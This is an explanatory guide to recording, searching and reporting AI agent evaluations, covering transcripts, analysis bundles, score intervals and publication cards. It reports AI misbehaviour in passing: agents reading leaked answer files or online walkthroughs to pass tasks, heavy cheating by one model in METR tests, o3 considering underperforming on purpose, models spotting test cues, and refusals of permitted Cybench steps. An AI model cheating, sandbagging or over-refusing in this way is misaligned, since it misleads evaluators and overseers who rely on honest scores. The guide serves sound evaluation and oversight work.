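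| After | Submission, the grader's input and rubric, and its decision | Whether the grader was right |

Error messages are worth keeping, even though cutting them would save space, because they are part of what the model saw. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, included error messages that displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), researchers discovered only later that this had given models a clue that they were being tested.

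Long runs need more than a log of one conversation. Pilditch and colleagues analysed an attempt in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper. The attempt generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work by 79 sub-agents, so a transcript of the main agent alone would have left most of them out. The main conversation also outgrew the model's input limit eight times, and each time the scaffold compacted it into a summary. The model no longer sees all of the original text after a compaction, so the harness has to save both the original and the summary.

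Human operators sent that agent 57 messages, many to sort out permissions and credentials. The agent therefore did not work alone, though this doesn't mean that the operators did the research. The sub-agents also cooperated through shared files. Pilditch and colleagues found 922 cases of one session reading a file that another had written, and could not classify the purpose of 558 of them. They suggest that harnesses record what each read returned and which version of the file it came from.

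Token counts need separate fields for input, output, reasoning and text cached from earlier calls. Providers price these differently, and analysts can't split a total later. A missing count should stay missing, because a zero would mean the model used no tokens.

### Hidden reasoning and personal data

Reasoning text is often the most revealing part of a transcript, but some providers return only a summary of it and others hide it completely. Kirgis and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's model o3 considered underperforming on purpose before it gave an honest answer. The answer alone would not have revealed this, and a short summary might have omitted it.

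The harness should save whatever reasoning it receives and record whether the reasoning was complete, summarised or hidden. Without that label, a later reader may search the summaries for signs of deception, find none, and take this as stronger evidence of honesty than it is. A developer testing its own model can usually keep the full text and has little excuse for saving only the summary. Even the full text is imperfect evidence, since it does not always include what influenced the model's answer.

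Transcripts can also contain personal data, for example from web pages the agent visited or from real conversations used as test material. They may contain passwords too, for example when an operator gives an agent credentials during a run. Dubois and colleagues include removing sensitive information among the steps for preparing logs, but crude removal can destroy evidence. Two faults in the airline tasks were a mismatched customer name and a mismatched date of birth. Those customers were fictional, but replacing every name with the same blank would have erased the name mismatch. Consistent placeholders, such as "Person 1" and "Person 2", hide the names and preserve the mismatch. It also helps to record what was replaced and why, and to make the replacements on a copy if the evaluator may lawfully keep the original.

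### How long to keep transcripts, and which ones

Saving storage space is usually a weak reason to delete transcripts. An agent's scaffold usually resends the whole conversation with each model call, so a harness that saves every request in full stores the same text repeatedly. If an attempt has 200 steps of equal length, the requests contain 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 steps of text, about 100 times as much as the conversation itself. It is better to save each message once and list which messages went into each call. In the invented evaluation, 500 attempts of at most 2 million tokens each come to at most a billion tokens, or roughly 4 GB of plain text. Storing that much text costs far less than repeating the run.

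Evaluators may need a transcript long after the run. Users of SWE-bench, for example, discovered that agents could read future fixes in a project's version history. They could check how far this had affected the leaderboard because its repository had kept the transcripts of earlier submissions. The example comes from *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in December 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A sensible minimum is to keep transcripts for as long as anyone relies on the score, for example to justify the release of a model still in use. Data-protection rules may require an evaluator to delete personal data sooner, which is a good reason to replace that data early.

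Failed and superseded runs are the easiest to lose. Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs before they start their analysis, which is reasonable if they only want to study finished attempts. But if the evaluator also deletes those runs from the archive, nobody can find out why they were incomplete. Transect's default could also mislead, because it selects the earliest successful attempt if the user doesn't choose one. That transcript may be convenient to read first, but it isn't a fair sample of the attempts.

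An evaluator who replaces a run should keep the old transcripts in the archive and note why the run was replaced. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the evaluator repeated it because a server failed or because the score was unwelcome. In the invented evaluation, each of the 12 restarted attempts should have two transcripts, one that broke off and one that the grader scored.

### Searching with other models

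Evaluations can produce more transcripts than people can read. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, and many transcripts from its evaluations are the equivalent of dozens of pages long. Reading all 6,390 at ten minutes each would take one person more than 1,000 hours.

The simplest searches don't use a language model. A program can list all attempts that hit a limit, all "command not found" errors, or all passes that took suspiciously few steps. But a keyword search can miss many cases of a behavior, as Dubois and colleagues found when they investigated low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. They read a few transcripts and noticed that models sometimes declined a step as too dangerous. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only a few cases, because models refused in many ways, sometimes without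 any of the obvious words. The team then defined four degrees of refusal and had a language model classify each transcript.

CAISI recommends starting with a reviewer model that flags too much, then having people read the flagged transcripts and tighten the instructions. It found reviewer models more reliable when given each task's intended solution and whether the attempt had passed. The models also return message numbers, so a person can go straight to the relevant passage. In its own stored logs, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three Cybench attempts, and o3 one, by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. People confirmed every successful case CAISI reports, but it acknowledges that the search may have missed others.

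Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles that help an evaluator decide how good such a search has to be. The first is to decide what the search is for, because that determines which errors matter. In a search for deleted databases, false alarms do little harm because a person can quickly dismiss them, while a missed case may be serious. Someone estimating how often a behaviour occurs has to worry about both. The second principle is to check that the logs contain what the search needs. For example, a reviewer has to see the task's rules to tell whether the agent broke them.

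Their third principle is to write a precise rubric and test the labels against human judgement, on transcripts not used to develop it. The last principle is to compare the labels with the outcomes. CAISI's reviewers found that agents often tried to guess the secret string on Cybench but never succeeded, so guessing had not inflated the scores. A difference in outcomes doesn't show that the behaviour caused it. To establish that, Kirgis and colleagues want an experiment or something close to one.

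### Checking the search against human readers

Precision and recall measure how well a search agrees with human readers. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the humans also flag, and recall is the share of the humans' cases that the search finds. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers had identified, for a recall of 92% and a precision of 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. These results are good enough for choosing what a person should read, but deleting every flagged task would have removed several sound ones.

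Two models can agree and still be wrong. Both flagged the same 29 tasks, but the researchers considered at least four of those sound. Human judgement is also imperfect. A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand, and it agreed with the researchers on 41.

The choice of transcripts for human reading can hide a search's mistakes. Dubois and colleagues recommend including transcripts that the search did not flag and hiding its verdicts from the human readers. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) shows how hard it is to do both. One of its authors rated 65 transcripts for signs that a model had said it suspected a test. The rater could not see the names of the tested models or the judges, but could read the judges' verdicts and explanations, which may have biased the ratings towards agreement. At least one judge had flagged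 every transcript, so the comparison could not detect cases that all the judges had missed, as the paper acknowledges.

Even a near-perfect result needs a record of how it was produced. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 (a measure combining precision and recall) for their refusal search on 400 samples. After seeing the results, they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the search with the same validation set again. The revision probably improved the definition, but the second comparison was no longer an independent test. They also name GPT-5 as the model they validated but then give the result for Sonnet 4, so a reader can't be sure which model the 0.998 describes.

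### What to record about the search

A model-assisted search is itself a small evaluation, so it needs its own record. Pilditch and colleagues advise keeping the source transcripts, the selection of tasks and attempts, the category definitions, the judge models and their settings, any custom code, the stored results, and the software and model versions where available. They also recommend documenting how the categories were validated, or that they were not.

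The stored results should include each judge's answers, refusals and failed calls, as well as the final label. Agreement can look high because few judges answered. Transect can reuse cached responses to save money, so a repeated search may return the first search's answers and seem perfectly consistent. To measure how much a judge's answers vary, the analyst has to start with an empty cache and record having done so.

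Absent labels need the same caution. In the machine-learning attempt, the judge classified 580 outputs of the main agent and labelled only two as forming a hypothesis. The agent may rarely have formed hypotheses, or the judge may have missed some in outputs that were mainly about something else, because it had to choose one label per output. Pilditch and colleagues leave both explanations open, and readers can examine them because the definitions and the underlying turns are available.

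*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) is a good example of how to document human annotation. Its published files contain 2,160 transcripts, the judges' prompts and model versions, the rubric, the blinded material given to two annotators, both sets of original labels, and written reasons for how disagreements were settled. Readers can use the original labels to calculate how often the annotators disagreed, which they couldn't do from the final labels alone. The paper also discloses that the second annotator was a colleague of the author.

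### The false passes and crashes in the invented evaluation

After the run, the developer in the invented example searched all 500 transcripts. It found that 15 of the 220 passes came from reading a leaked answer file and that 20 of the 280 failures were container crashes.

The developer could not have found the 15 false passes from the grader's records alone, because the submitted strings were correct. It searched the tool results for each secret string and noted where it first appeared. In a legitimate attempt, the string arrives in a reply from the practice server after the agent has exploited the security flaw. In these 15 attempts, it first appeared when the agent opened a file in its own container. The tool call showed the file's path, the tool result showed its contents, and the agent submitted the string in its next output. The developer then checked the original container image,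 which it could identify from the hash in the manifest. The file was already there, so the agents had not written it after solving the task.

CAISI had a similar problem with Cybench, when agents found an answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. An exact search would miss an encoded copy of the answer, so the developer also had a model compare each passing attempt with the intended solution. A person confirmed all 15 cases.

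Each of the 20 transcripts of crashed attempts ended with an ordinary command and no result. The grader recorded a failure because there was no submission, the same grade an agent gets when it runs out of steps. However, the harness had recorded an environment error as the stop reason, and the container events showed that the cause was a lack of memory. Token and step counts were below their limits. A reviewer who saw only the messages might have thought that the agent had given up.

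These records don't show whether the 20 agents would have succeeded, or whether the 15 could have solved their tasks without the file. The developer's decision about how to count the 35 attempts belongs in the analysis bundle.

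## The analysis bundle: from attempts to the published number

The 35 disputed attempts in the invented evaluation make up 7% of the run. The score ranges from 41.0% to 44.1%, depending on how the developer counts them. That difference is large enough to determine whether the upper end of the interval falls below the developer's 50% limit. An outsider therefore needs to know which counting rule the developer used, and whether it chose the rule before or after seeing the results.

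The analysis bundle contains the evidence on both points. It includes the plan, a log of deviations from it, a row of data for each attempt, a count of attempts at each stage from planned to analysed, a check of the grader against human readers, the code, and a table linking each published number to a script and a data file. Analysts produce most of this anyway when calculating a score, so the extra work is mainly keeping it organised.

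### What to decide before the run

The plan starts with the question the evaluation is meant to answer. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international measurement network agree that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run an evaluation. "How good is the model at hacking?" is too vague, because almost any result could answer it. The plan also needs a main measure, rules for attempts that go wrong, and a decision rule.

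When the main measure is loosely defined, the same data can produce very different results. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) uses records of 100 groups of people who discussed a reasoning problem, and counts how many ended in full consensus. The rate is 24.0% using the answers carried forward by the dataset's own tracker. It is 52.0% using the answers people actually submitted, which leaves 98 eligible groups, and 57.0% if members who never posted a message are excluded. Among the 45 groups in which everyone posted, it is 51.1%.

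The paper reports all four rates with the number of eligible groups. It also discloses that the researchers added the 51.1% estimate after seeing the data, which matters because their headline comparison uses it.

Agent evaluations raise similar problems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), one model plays the user and the computer environment for the model under test. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach, for example when the tested model suspects a test. One attempt can therefore have several branches, and the suspicion may appear on only one of them. The paper reports how often a behaviour occurs on the last branch, how often it occurs on any branch, and its average rate over all branches. An evaluator who plans to headline only one of these figures should choose it in advance.

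The developer in the invented example fixed the following plan before the run:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model solve tasks of this kind with safeguards off? |
| Main measure | Legitimate solutions divided by all 500 planned attempts |
| Server error | Restart the attempt and keep both transcripts |
| Answer obtained without exploiting the security flaw | Failure |
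| No submission for any other reason | Failure |
| Interval | 95%, calculated from the averages of the 100 tasks |
| Decision | Threshold ruled out if the upper end is below 50% |

### What registering the plan adds

A plan kept on the developer's own computer is useful to the team but proves little to anyone else, because the team could have edited it after the run. In a pre-registration, the evaluator files the plan with an outside service that records the date. Readers can then tell planned analyses from later ones, and it is much harder for the evaluator to try several measures and present the most flattering one as the original choice. If the registry is public, readers can also see evaluations that were registered but never reported.

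The most detailed proposal for AI is *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the project plan phase, evaluators submit the plan to a time-stamped repository. At the end of the conclusions phase, they add the final report and explain every deviation from the plan. The registration can be public, or evaluators can share it only with a review board or another trusted party, which suits plans that describe dangerous tasks.

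Carro and colleagues stress that evaluators can still change the plan or explore the data, as long as readers can see that they did. They apply the protocol to six cases. Five are existing studies fitted to the template afterwards, and one is hypothetical. These cases suggest that the format suits quite different evaluations, but they can't show whether evaluators who follow it from the start report their results more honestly.

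Pre-registration works well in medicine partly because collecting the data takes months. An AI evaluation can finish overnight, so an evaluator can see the score and then register a plan as if the test hadn't been run. Carro and colleagues call this covert post-registration. They expect public registration to discourage it because reviewers may ask for changes that can't be made once the study is finished.

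*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter remedy for p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until the desired result appears. Researchers develop their procedure on current models and register it with a list of eligible model families. They then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody can have tuned the procedure to that model, because it wasn't available when the procedure was registered.

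The study tested the idea on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written (none should be), and how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories (about half the time). It tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diaries. The hack failed on the next model in 73.9% of the review cases and 72.7% of the diary cases. In the pre-registered part of the study, seven combinations had hacked the previous model, and only one of them still worked on the new one.

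The diary figure probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. With 100 diaries, an unbiased procedure would reach 53% by chance nearly a third of the time, so some of the "hacks" that disappeared may have been chance results that didn't recur. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and they report results for a range of limits.

A developer that has to evaluate its own unreleased model can't wait for the next one, but it can do the work in the same order. It can write and debug the analysis on transcripts from an older model, deposit the plan and code with an outsider, and only then run the new model on the tasks. The developer could still have run the new model on them secretly beforehand.

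Thomas and colleagues also offer a registration template that covers unusable output. The evaluator defines what counts as an invalid answer and how to handle it, such as retrying once with identical settings and excluding the answer if it is still invalid. The evaluator also sets a rate of invalid answers above which they will abandon the model, a rule few teams would think of before they needed it.

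Registration doesn't improve the tasks themselves. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, points out that registration doesn't guarantee construct validity (that a test measures what it is supposed to measure). The post adds that fixing the type of statistical model in advance can be needlessly restrictive when the aim is prediction. For agent evaluations, the bigger difficulty is probably that nobody can foresee every loophole, so even a good plan needs a general rule for handling surprises.

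The other common worry is the time and effort pre-registration takes. Uploading a finished plan takes minutes. Having an outsider confirm before the run that the model, tasks and settings match the plan takes staff time on both sides and could delay a release, so it is harder to justify for routine tests. Planning can also save time. Carro and colleagues cite UK AISI as using pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

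Shared guidance on such practices is recent. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the group Evals-Consensus published recommendations in June 2026 for constructing, documenting and reporting evaluations. The recommendations are based on a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see the panel's answers between rounds.

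The plan, its date and the link to its registration belong in the bundle, since the published card is unlikely to include the plan. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to linked registrations, because their cards collect only what evaluators are likely to publish anyway.

### One row per attempt, and a count that adds up

The main data file has one row for each attempt. These three rows are from the invented evaluation:

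| Task | Attempt | Stop reason | Grader's verdict | Reviewed verdict | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | 3 | Submission | Pass | Pass | |
| 042 | 1 | Submission | Pass | Fail | Read the leaked answer file |
| 063 | 5 | Environment error | Fail | Fail | Container ran out of memory |

The grader's verdict and the reviewed verdict need separate columns. If the analyst overwrites the grader's verdict, nobody can recompute the raw 44.0% or see how much the review changed. Each row also needs the run's identifier, the transcript's hash and the reviewer's name or role, so that an auditor can trace a disputed row to its evidence.

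A flow count shows what happened to the attempts between the plan and the result. The developer planned 500 attempts but started 512, because 12 broke off and had to be restarted. The grader passed 220 of the 500 completed attempts and failed 280. The review changed 15 passes to failures but removed none of the attempts, so the main analysis still has 500: 205 legitimate solutions, 260 ordinary failures, 20 crashes and 15 false passes.

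The bundle should also give the count by task. If the 20 crashes are spread over 20 tasks, each of those tasks loses one of its five attempts when the crashes are discarded. If the crashes are instead all five attempts at each of four tasks that need a lot of memory, discarding them removes those tasks from the evaluation. The score would then cover only 96 tasks, and the missing four might be unusually hard.

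The deviation log records the date of each change, the reason for it, its effect on the score, and whether the person who made it had already seen the results. Here is an invented example of an entry in the developer's log: "16 September. Found 20 container crashes. The plan has no separate rule for them, so they remain failures. Added a calculation without them. Results already known." The note that the results were already known is mildly embarrassing, but it is the part an outsider most needs. Changing 15 false passes to failures doesn't need an entry, because the plan already required it.

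### Counting the false passes and the crashes

The developer can count the 35 attempts in several defensible ways. The table also gives the upper end of the 95% interval, assuming the spread between tasks stays the same under every counting rule.

| Treatment | Calculation | Score | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts unchanged | 220/500 | 44.0% | 50.9% |
| False passes and crashes both count as failures (the plan) | 205/500 | 41.0% | 47.9% |
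| False passes discarded, crashes count as failures | 205/485 | 42.3% | 49.1% |
| Crashes discarded, false passes count as failures | 205/480 | 42.7% | 49.6% |
| Both discarded | 205/465 | 44.1% | 50.9% |

Three of the five rules exclude the threshold. One of the two discarded groups had raised the score and the other had lowered it, so the faults nearly cancel out. The raw score is 44.0%, and discarding both groups gives 44.1%. A reader who saw only those two figures might conclude that the faults hardly mattered.

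Each rule relies on a guess about how the agent would have done without the leaked file. Counting a false pass as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task. Discarding it assumes, in effect, that the agent would have done about as well as in the other attempts. An agent that finds an answer file has little reason to attack the server, so its transcript may not show whether it could have.

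The crashes require the same kind of guess. If all 20 crashed agents had succeeded, the planned score would have risen from 205/500 to 225/500, or 45.0%.

The plan gives the lowest score in the table. Clinical trials often keep every patient in the analysis and count dropouts as failures, which makes it harder for a drug company to show that its drug works. A developer testing for dangerous abilities benefits from the same rule, because a low score helps it show that the model is below the threshold. The developer fixed the rule in advance, so it can't have chosen it to get this result, but it should still publish the alternative scores.

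A better option is to replace the guesses with data by repeating all 35 attempts with more memory and without the answer file. At the cap of $40 per attempt, this would cost at most $1,400. The developer should report these as additional attempts with their own manifest, because it would have decided to make them after seeing the first results.

With other measures, the choice of rule can change the result far more. METR summarises an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as how long a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to R&D World, detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before.

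METR (2026) normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Discarding attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so it was not a neutral choice. METR published all three figures and declined to call any of them a robust measurement. That is more useful than confidently reporting only 11.3 hours would have been, even though that figure follows from METR's standard rule.

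### Checking the grader against people

A check of the grader should cover both its passes and its failures. Souly and colleagues used a language model to flag attempts in which an AI research assistant had sabotaged safety research. People then read a subset of the flagged attempts, and every one they read was a false alarm. A headline figure based on the grader's flags would have reported sabotage that the readers couldn't find. But reading only flagged attempts can't show whether the grader missed any sabotage. The team also found the grader hard to tune because they had no confirmed case to learn from.

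In the invented evaluation, the transcript search dealt with the passes. For the failures, suppose someone reads a random 60 of the 260 ordinary ones and finds no solution that the grader overlooked. By an approximation called the rule of three, if *n* checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 3/60, or 5%. Five percent of 260 is 13 attempts, so counting missed solutions could raise the score by up to 2.6 percentage points.

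If the grader is itself a model and makes errors at a known rate, the analyst can correct for them. Let *T* be the true success rate, *f* the share of real failures that the grader passes, and *m* the share of real successes that it fails. The observed rate is then

*O* = *T*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *T*)*f*,

and solving for the true rate gives

*T* = (*O* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

If the true success rate is 41%, a grader that passes 10% of failures and fails 5% of successes would give a measured rate of about 44.9%. The correction depends on those two error rates, which are estimated from a limited number of human judgements, so the published interval should include the uncertainty in both. The error rates also need to be measured on outputs from the model under test, because a grader may be more accurate on one model's writing style than on another's.

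Plain percentages of agreement can make a poor grader look good when most attempts fail. If two graders each pass 10% of attempts at random, they agree 82% of the time (both fail 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both pass 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders with these pass rates who agree 85% of the time have a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. In their literature review, Reuel and colleagues report high kappas, between 0.865 and 0.895, for two reviewers who sorted recommendations into categories.

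The grader's identity can matter as well. AI Evaluation Digest describes EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark of how well 22 models avoid behaving like clingy companions. A Claude Opus model made every judgement about violations, and Claude models came first in four of the nine categories. They may well deserve those rankings, but the grader may also be lenient towards a style it shares. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human judgements of answers from several model families.

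### How wide the interval should be

The simplest formula for the standard error treats all 500 attempts as independent. With a success rate *p* of 0.41, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.41 × 0.59/500) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. That is plus or minus 4.3 points, or 36.7% to 45.3%.

Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent, though. If the model always solved 41 of the tasks and never solved the other 59, the second to fifth attempts at each task would add no information. The developer would in effect have 100 observations, and the standard error would be 4.9 points.

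To allow for this, the analyst first averages the five attempts at each task and then measures how much the 100 averages differ. In the invented evaluation, their standard deviation is 0.35. The standard error is this figure divided by the square root of the number of tasks, which gives 0.35/√100 = 0.035, or 3.5 points. The interval is 41.0% plus or minus 6.9 points, or 34.1% to 47.9%. This is the interval in the developer's plan.

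A standard deviation of 0.35 is plausible for five attempts per task. If every task had the same 41% chance of success, random variation alone would give the task averages a standard deviation of about 0.22, and both methods would give 2.2 points. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the standard deviation would be about 0.49. The invented model is between these two cases, because some tasks are much easier for it than others, but there are few it is certain to solve or certain to fail.

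The right interval depends on what the developer wants to make a claim about. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its publication AI 800-3 from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST finds that evaluators often report one percentage without making clear which they mean.

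The interval from 34.1% to 47.9% is for generalized accuracy. It allows for the possibility that another 100 tasks of the same kind would have been easier or harder. The developer's decision rule should use this interval because the developer wants to know about hacking ability, not just performance on these particular tasks.

For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so only luck within each task contributes to the standard error. The variance of the task averages is 0.35², or about 0.12. Judging by how much the five attempts at each task disagree, about 0.03 of this comes from luck and the rest from real differences between tasks. The standard error for the same 100 tasks is therefore √(0.03/100), or 1.7 points, which gives an interval from 37.6% to 44.4%. This interval describes the results the developer would probably get by running the same tasks again many times.

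The simple formula's interval of plus or minus 4.3 points is too wide for the fixed tasks and too narrow for the broader population of tasks. It would be correct for 500 different tasks with one attempt each.

The developer can use the same figures to decide how to spend money on a better estimate. NIST notes that more attempts per question make estimates of generalized accuracy more precise. In the invented evaluation, the gain would be small. Making 20 attempts at each task instead of five would reduce the standard error only from 3.5 to about 3.2 points, because the differences between tasks would remain. Spreading the same 2,000 attempts over 400 tasks, with five attempts each, would reduce it to about 1.8 points, but writing 300 more good cybersecurity tasks would cost more than rerunning the existing ones.

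All this assumes that the 100 tasks are a fair sample of the hacking the developer is interested in, which no formula can check. If the tasks were chosen because they were easy to grade automatically, the interval doesn't apply to tasks that are harder to grade. Tasks can also be related. If ten of them use variants of the same server, the model may solve or fail them together, and the analyst should average the results within each group of related tasks before calculating the spread.

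AI 800-3 demonstrates a more elaborate approach, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a question depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. The statistician estimates ability and difficulty together from all the results. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and often obtained narrower intervals than with simple averages. The approach requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can test against the data.

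The difficulty estimates are useful in their own right. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Humans and language models may struggle with different questions, or the labels may be wrong. The method can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. Models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tests, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

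For the invented evaluation, with one model and five attempts per task, per-task averages are probably good enough. If the developer used a mixed model, the bundle would need to include both the mixed model's full specification and the result from the per-task averages.

A change in the statistical model can alter published results without any new attempts. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2026, METR reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that a fix to its modelling had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A reader who has only the old and new horizons might think the agent had become worse, but an outsider with the rows for each attempt and both versions of the code can calculate how much of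 the difference the fix accounts for.

### Code and the source of each number

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* recommends that evaluators develop, version and document their code, and review detailed results for errors. For the bundle, this means a saved version of the analysis code, a list of the exact library versions it uses, and ideally one command that produces all the published numbers from the file of attempts. If the analysis uses random resampling, the bundle also needs the random seed.

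A written formula doesn't always replace the code. To calculate a standard deviation, the Python library NumPy divides by the number of values by default, while pandas divides by one less. The difference is negligible with 100 tasks, but with five the pandas result is 12% larger, which could confuse anyone trying to reproduce a published interval.

The last part of the bundle links each published number to its source. The invented evaluation has these entries:

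| Published number | Script | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 512 started, 500 graded | flow.py | Harness log |
| 44.0% | score.py | attempts.csv, grader's verdict |
| 41.0% | score.py | attempts.csv, reviewed verdict |
| 34.1% to 47.9% | interval.py | attempts.csv, reviewed verdict averaged by task |
| 42.3%, 42.7% and 44.1% | sensitivity.py | attempts.csv, reviewed verdict without the discarded attempts |

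Reuel and colleagues built something similar for public results. Their system links each result to a specific benchmark, subset and metric. For example, it links the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a particular version of the test, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Readers can then see which measurement the number comes from, but usually not how to recompute it. In their database, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

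Their own paper would have benefited from such a table. The abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the introduction gives 101,955 results and 12 interviews. The database and the study probably grew while the paper was being written, and somebody updated one passage but not the other. A script that inserts the current numbers into the text prevents this. Where people copy numbers by hand, someone should check each one, including those in the abstract, against the table before publication.

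## The publication card: what a reader needs beside the score

Most people who rely on a score will never open the analysis bundle. A customer or an official who sees the invented evaluation's 41.0% will probably read at most a page or two about it. The publication card has to be that short and still cover what the number means and how far to trust it.

Since 2025, several groups have proposed lists of what such a document should contain. The lists overlap a good deal, but they describe different things, such as a single test, a whole model or the circumstances of an audit. Some of the names are also easy to confuse, as with EvalCards and Evaluation Cards, which are separate proposals.

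### The proposed formats

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test, such as who carried it out and who paid them. A few months later, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard for reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) summarise all the evaluations of one model. Eval Factsheets (Bordes and colleagues, December 2025) is a framework for describing how an evaluation works. Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) are web pages that software assembles from public databases.

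Public bodies such as Canada's ISED and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also published guidance in 2026. NIST released its practices for automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, as an initial public draft in January 2026, and Reuel and colleagues were still citing that draft in June. CAISI demonstrates its preferred form of reporting in its own reports, such as the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

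| Format | Purpose | Unit | Audience | Distinctive fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues: Audit Cards, April 2025 | Put a test in context | One audit | Regulators, users, other auditors | Auditors' pay and conflicts of interest, their access, when the result expires |
| McCaslin and colleagues: STREAM, August 2025 | Let outsiders judge how rigorous a test was | Each benchmark in a model report | Developers and their reviewers | Scores that would rule a capability in or out |
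| Dhar and colleagues: EvalCards, November 2025 | Summarise a model's tests | One model | Model users, oversight bodies | Languages tested, outside risk assessments, how to challenge a claim |
| Bordes and colleagues: Eval Factsheets, December 2025 | Describe how an evaluation works | One evaluation | Its makers and users | Who made the test, evidence that it is reliable |
| Reuel and colleagues: Evaluation Cards, June 2026 | Show what public reports omit | One result, benchmark or model | Researchers, policy staff | Automatic warnings about gaps and conflicting scores |
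| ISED, 2026 | Set out the minimum to share | One evaluation | Evaluators | Conflict of interest |
| International network, 2026 | Align practice across countries | A round of automated tests | Public institutes, other evaluators | Checks for illegitimate passes |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Align practice for automated benchmarks | One benchmark evaluation | Evaluators | Advice on running the test as well as reporting it |
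| CAISI reports, 2026 | Publish a government test | One model | Policymakers, the public | Methods and results from an evaluator outside the company |

Whether a card describes a whole model or a single evaluation matters more in practice than which fields it lists. A whole-model card gives each benchmark one line, which leaves no room to explain excluded attempts or a decision rule. Readers can still learn a lot from its empty fields. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their card for the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base, they had to enter "N.A." as the metric for six of the model's eleven ability scores, and the sections for safety tests and third-party risk assessments were empty. In an ordinary announcement, a reader would see eleven scores and might not think about the missing metrics, safety tests or risk assessments.

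### STREAM's six groups of criteria

STREAM goes into the most detail about a single test. Version 1 covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a reviewer awards half a point for meeting the minimum standard, one point for meeting a higher standard, and nothing otherwise.

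Only information in the developer's own report counts. If a benchmark's designers published human scores and the developer leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them. This rule causes some duplication, but it saves readers from assembling the evidence themselves.

The criteria on threat relevance require a report to name the capability it measures and the threat that makes the capability matter, including the type of attacker and the kind of attack. The report must also explain which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. Full credit requires the actual score ranges and a statement of whether the evaluators chose them before the test. The report also needs a sample task and answer, redacted if necessary, with a note on how typical they are.

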